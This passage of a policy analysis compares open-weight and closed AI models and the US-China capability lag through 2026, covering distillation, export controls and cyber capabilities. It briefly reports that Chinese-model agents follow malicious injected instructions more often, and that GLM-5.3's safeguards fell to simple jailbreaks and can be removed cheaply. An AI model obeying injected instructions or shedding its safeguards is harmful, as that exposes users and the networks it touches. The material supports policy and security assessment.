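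NTIA gave no comparable example for China, so it is unclear how much help to a rival would justify a restriction. Measuring the runway would not settle this, because the runway compares open models with closed ones. Withers's strategy requires comparing American models with Chinese ones, and NTIA did not list that comparison among its indicators. The agency also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks.

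### What NTIA took from the filing

NTIA cited Withers's response in two of the report's 286 endnotes. In note 84, it quoted his sentence about Chinese labs and Llama to support a statement that "leading labs" had used Llama 2's architecture and training process to develop similarly capable models. The main text omits the word "Chinese", although the statement appears in a passage about countries of concern. NTIA used the example much as Withers had, to show that foreign developers can learn how to build models from a release.

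The citation in note 145 is stranger. It quotes his remark about where the best coding models come from, which was part of his warning about hostile states and hacking, but NTIA attached it to a passage about the benefits of open weights for healthcare, conservation and other public-interest work.

NTIA cited a February 2024 *New York Times* article, not Withers, for the argument that open weights let countries avoid the chip controls. The agency had also already asked about foreign adversaries in its request for comment. The similarity between their arguments is therefore not evidence that he influenced the report beyond those two citations. NTIA relied much more visibly on a paper about marginal risk by Sayash Kapoor, one of the Stanford signatories, and his colleagues, which it cited in more than a dozen endnotes.

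## How the forecasts and advice held up in 2025 and 2026

Withers expected open models to have more trouble keeping up with closed ones. Commenters put the lag at 6 to 18 months in 2024, and most measurements since then have put it at 3 to 10 months. So the lag probably shrank at first, contrary to his forecast. Since early 2025, the evidence has been more mixed.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmark results into a single index of ability. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models were 3 months behind the best closed ones on average. By May 2026, it put the average since January at 4 months. For example, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The uncertainty in these scores is large, so a one-month change in the average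 is weak evidence of a trend. Kimi K2.6's range runs from 148 to 159, which spans the gap between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight months apart.

The US government's estimates of the lag between open and closed models are longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, compares the best Chinese models with the best American ones. This is nearly the same as comparing open models with closed ones, because the strongest open models are now Chinese and the strongest closed models are American. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8 months earlier.

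CAISI's method comes from the statistics of exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task depends on the difference between the two. The chance is 50% when ability and difficulty match, and on the scale CAISI reports, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by 10. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so if DeepSeek's model solves half the tasks at some difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of them.

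The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about 2 months behind. CAISI scored it at 74% against GPT-5.5's 81% on a well-known public test of software engineering, but at 44% against 78% on its own unpublished software test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests or accidentally train it on the answers, so the private results are probably the better guide.

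| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, general ability | About 6 months |

The last row comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which matched the Chinese model, released in June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

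The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said the gap had narrowed over two years to between 4 and 8 months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Withers may still prove right, but later than he expected. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

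### What happened to the four pressures

Cost did push some developers towards closed release. Withers had singled out Meta for its commitment to open models, but in April 2026 Meta offered its new Muse Spark model only through an API. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it also offered some of the best ones only through an API.

Catching up took much less computation than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier, and Kimi K2.5 scored far higher than GPT-4. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5 and scored only slightly better, though Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computation speculative. A developer that stays several months behind can use better methods and hardware than the leader had.

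Open developers also found funding, and many of their backers were in China. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), the Beijing company behind the GLM models, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion. According to CAISI, it was worth $65 billion by mid-July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that state investment funds and subsidised computing were helping leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses.

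Distillation weakened Withers's second pressure, secrecy. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains a new model to produce similar answers. The developer does not need the stronger model's weights or any knowledge of how it was trained. The answers can also include worked solutions, which are useful training data, so distillation eases the third pressure, the shortage of good text. But it can start only once the stronger model is available, so it is better at shortening a lag than eliminating one.

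The House Homeland Security Committee reported that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. It is less clear how much of the developers' progress this explains. The committees attributed "much" of it to extraction. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter analysis of Z.ai's next model, gives the simpler explanation that the company is very good at its work and has been developing the series since 2021. Both explanations can be true, because a lab needs considerable skill to turn another model's answers into a competitive model.

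The need for training data did not stop open developers either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. Recent models used 20 times as much data per parameter as was recommended based on the Chinchilla results.

Price competition favoured open-weight models, not closed ones as Withers had expected. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks, and by 2026 American developers were struggling to compete on price.

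### American companies on Chinese models

In 2024, Withers cited Chinese labs training their own models on Llama's design as the example of foreign dependence. By 2026, American companies were building products on Chinese models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this change was recent, because almost nobody had used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's models profitable.

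Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, attracted the most attention. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding. K3 also finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader text ranking and cost 40% less. The headline exaggerated, because these rankings cover only part of what the best models can do, and government testers soon found K3 well behind on cyber tasks.

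The House committees examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used in the American economy, but warned that nobody has a complete count because companies can download, adapt and rename a model and build it into other products.

A Chinese developer cannot take back a model these companies already have, but it can withhold the next one or change its terms. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The United States would have had the same limited leverage over Chinese labs under Withers's strategy.

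Security is also a concern for companies that use the models. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) cites a CAISI finding from September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. But when CAISI tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, against publicly known attacks of this kind, none succeeded, though American closed models were better at resisting more sophisticated attacks.

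### The release strategy and the chip controls

Withers suggested encouraging American open-weight releases near or slightly ahead of the best Chinese models, as long as the United States kept its lead. The United States still led in mid-2026, at least in general ability. Based on CAISI's comparison, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, this strategy would have favoured publishing the weights of GPT-5.2 or a slightly better model, while withholding those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models.

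American developers had not kept to that level. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about 5 points below a Qwen model that Alibaba had published two weeks earlier. The House committees concluded that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

The best reason for the strategy has also changed. Withers hoped that good American models might make Chinese labs complacent, but that seems unlikely now that those labs lead in open models. Releasing an American open model as good as the Chinese ones would mainly give American and allied companies an alternative. It would reveal less to China than in 2024, because Chinese labs can already build something similar.

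For the same reason, downloaded American weights now do little to undermine the chip controls. China's access to chips and to the outputs of American models matters more. A CNAS researcher wrote in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, 2026) that Chinese developers were smuggling American-designed chips, using data centres abroad to get around the controls, and distilling American models.

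It is hard to tell from Chinese models how much export controls limit their developers. The small amounts of computation used to train these models may reflect a shortage of chips, or developers may simply want open models that are cheap to train and run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which faced no export controls, used a similar amount to train gpt-oss-120b. If the controls do limit Chinese developers, the effect should be clearest in the largest training runs, where distillation is least able to substitute for computing power.

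### Cyber skills in open models

Withers's warning about cyberattacks has held up better than his forecast about the lag. He expected the danger to come from states adding secret data to open models, but the models already had many of the skills when they were released.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On one network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly 7 months earlier. The institute considered the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because there were fewer networks than tasks.

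On the same attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so attacking a well-protected company would be much harder. K3 also failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-development tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

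The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. Closed models often refuse hacking requests, so they presumably supply few useful examples to copy. If so, the obstacle did not last long. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and that, in the company's own tests, it beat two leading American models at finding known software flaws.

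CAISI's work on DeepSeek suggests treating developers' own results with caution, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 very capable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months before. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI also judged the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the capabilities closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

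The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that completely removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. This is more than the $200 it took for Llama 2 in 2023, but trivial for a government or a criminal group.

The lag still gave defenders some time. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted security teams, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open model appeared. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive a fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

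Several South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches in September and October 2026. Public reports cited by the House committees attribute them to someone using an open Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches confirm the general danger of misuse, but not Withers's scenario of a state training a model on secret files. Outsiders would find it much harder to get evidence of that.

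These results also show a problem with his release strategy. An American model slightly better than GLM-5.3 at everything would have hacking skills that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely in April. Developers would instead have to release a model that is competitive at ordinary work but weaker at hacking, which is difficult because both depend heavily on programming skill.

### Policy after NTIA's report

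In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 later that month, on 20 January. In May, the department announced that it would rescind the export rule. The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, encouraged open models.

The plan also required CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, as its parent agency, NIST, explained when it published the first results. CAISI was thus comparing American and Chinese models, which Withers's strategy required and NTIA had left out of its monitoring plan.

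The launch of Kimi K3 restarted the argument over restrictions. Eight days later, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and many other companies published a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter is dated 24 July, though CNAS's researcher called it the 27 July letter. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to fund computing and shared training data. They accepted that nobody can recall released weights, but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted remedies for unlawful extraction.

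The letter does not mention China. Its signatories include DoorDash, one of the companies whose use of Chinese models the House committees were examining, but not Anthropic. The recommendations in the committees' 20 November report included building an American alternative, tracking which models companies run, and penalising illicit extraction.

CNAS had by then turned its attention to Chinese releases. Daniel Remler's *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, made six recommendations:

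- The Commerce Department should publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency should issue alerts about these systems and set up a centre for sharing information on AI threats.
- The Commerce Department should establish security-testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers.
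- The Energy Department should run a classified programme that tests Chinese systems by attacking them.
- The State Department should meet monthly with a core group of allies.
- The Commerce Department should report twice a year on China's AI industry.

None of these would restrict American open weights. Remler shared Withers's concern about cyberattacks and his wish for regular government assessments, but he rejected the relative measure on which Withers's strategy depended. He wanted officials to judge risk "in absolute terms", by what Chinese systems can do, because ranking those systems against American ones can make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. CNAS gave the example of a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign on its own, which would threaten American security even if an American system were better. A relative measure is still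 useful for deciding whether an American release would give China anything new.

In August, Remler argued in Just Security that "neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks" would serve American interests. He wanted more testing and direct action to "degrade China's AI developers". While Withers had been concerned in 2024 with what American companies gave away, Remler's main targets were the chips and model outputs that Chinese companies obtained without permission. On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed part of this problem when it issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access to computing power.
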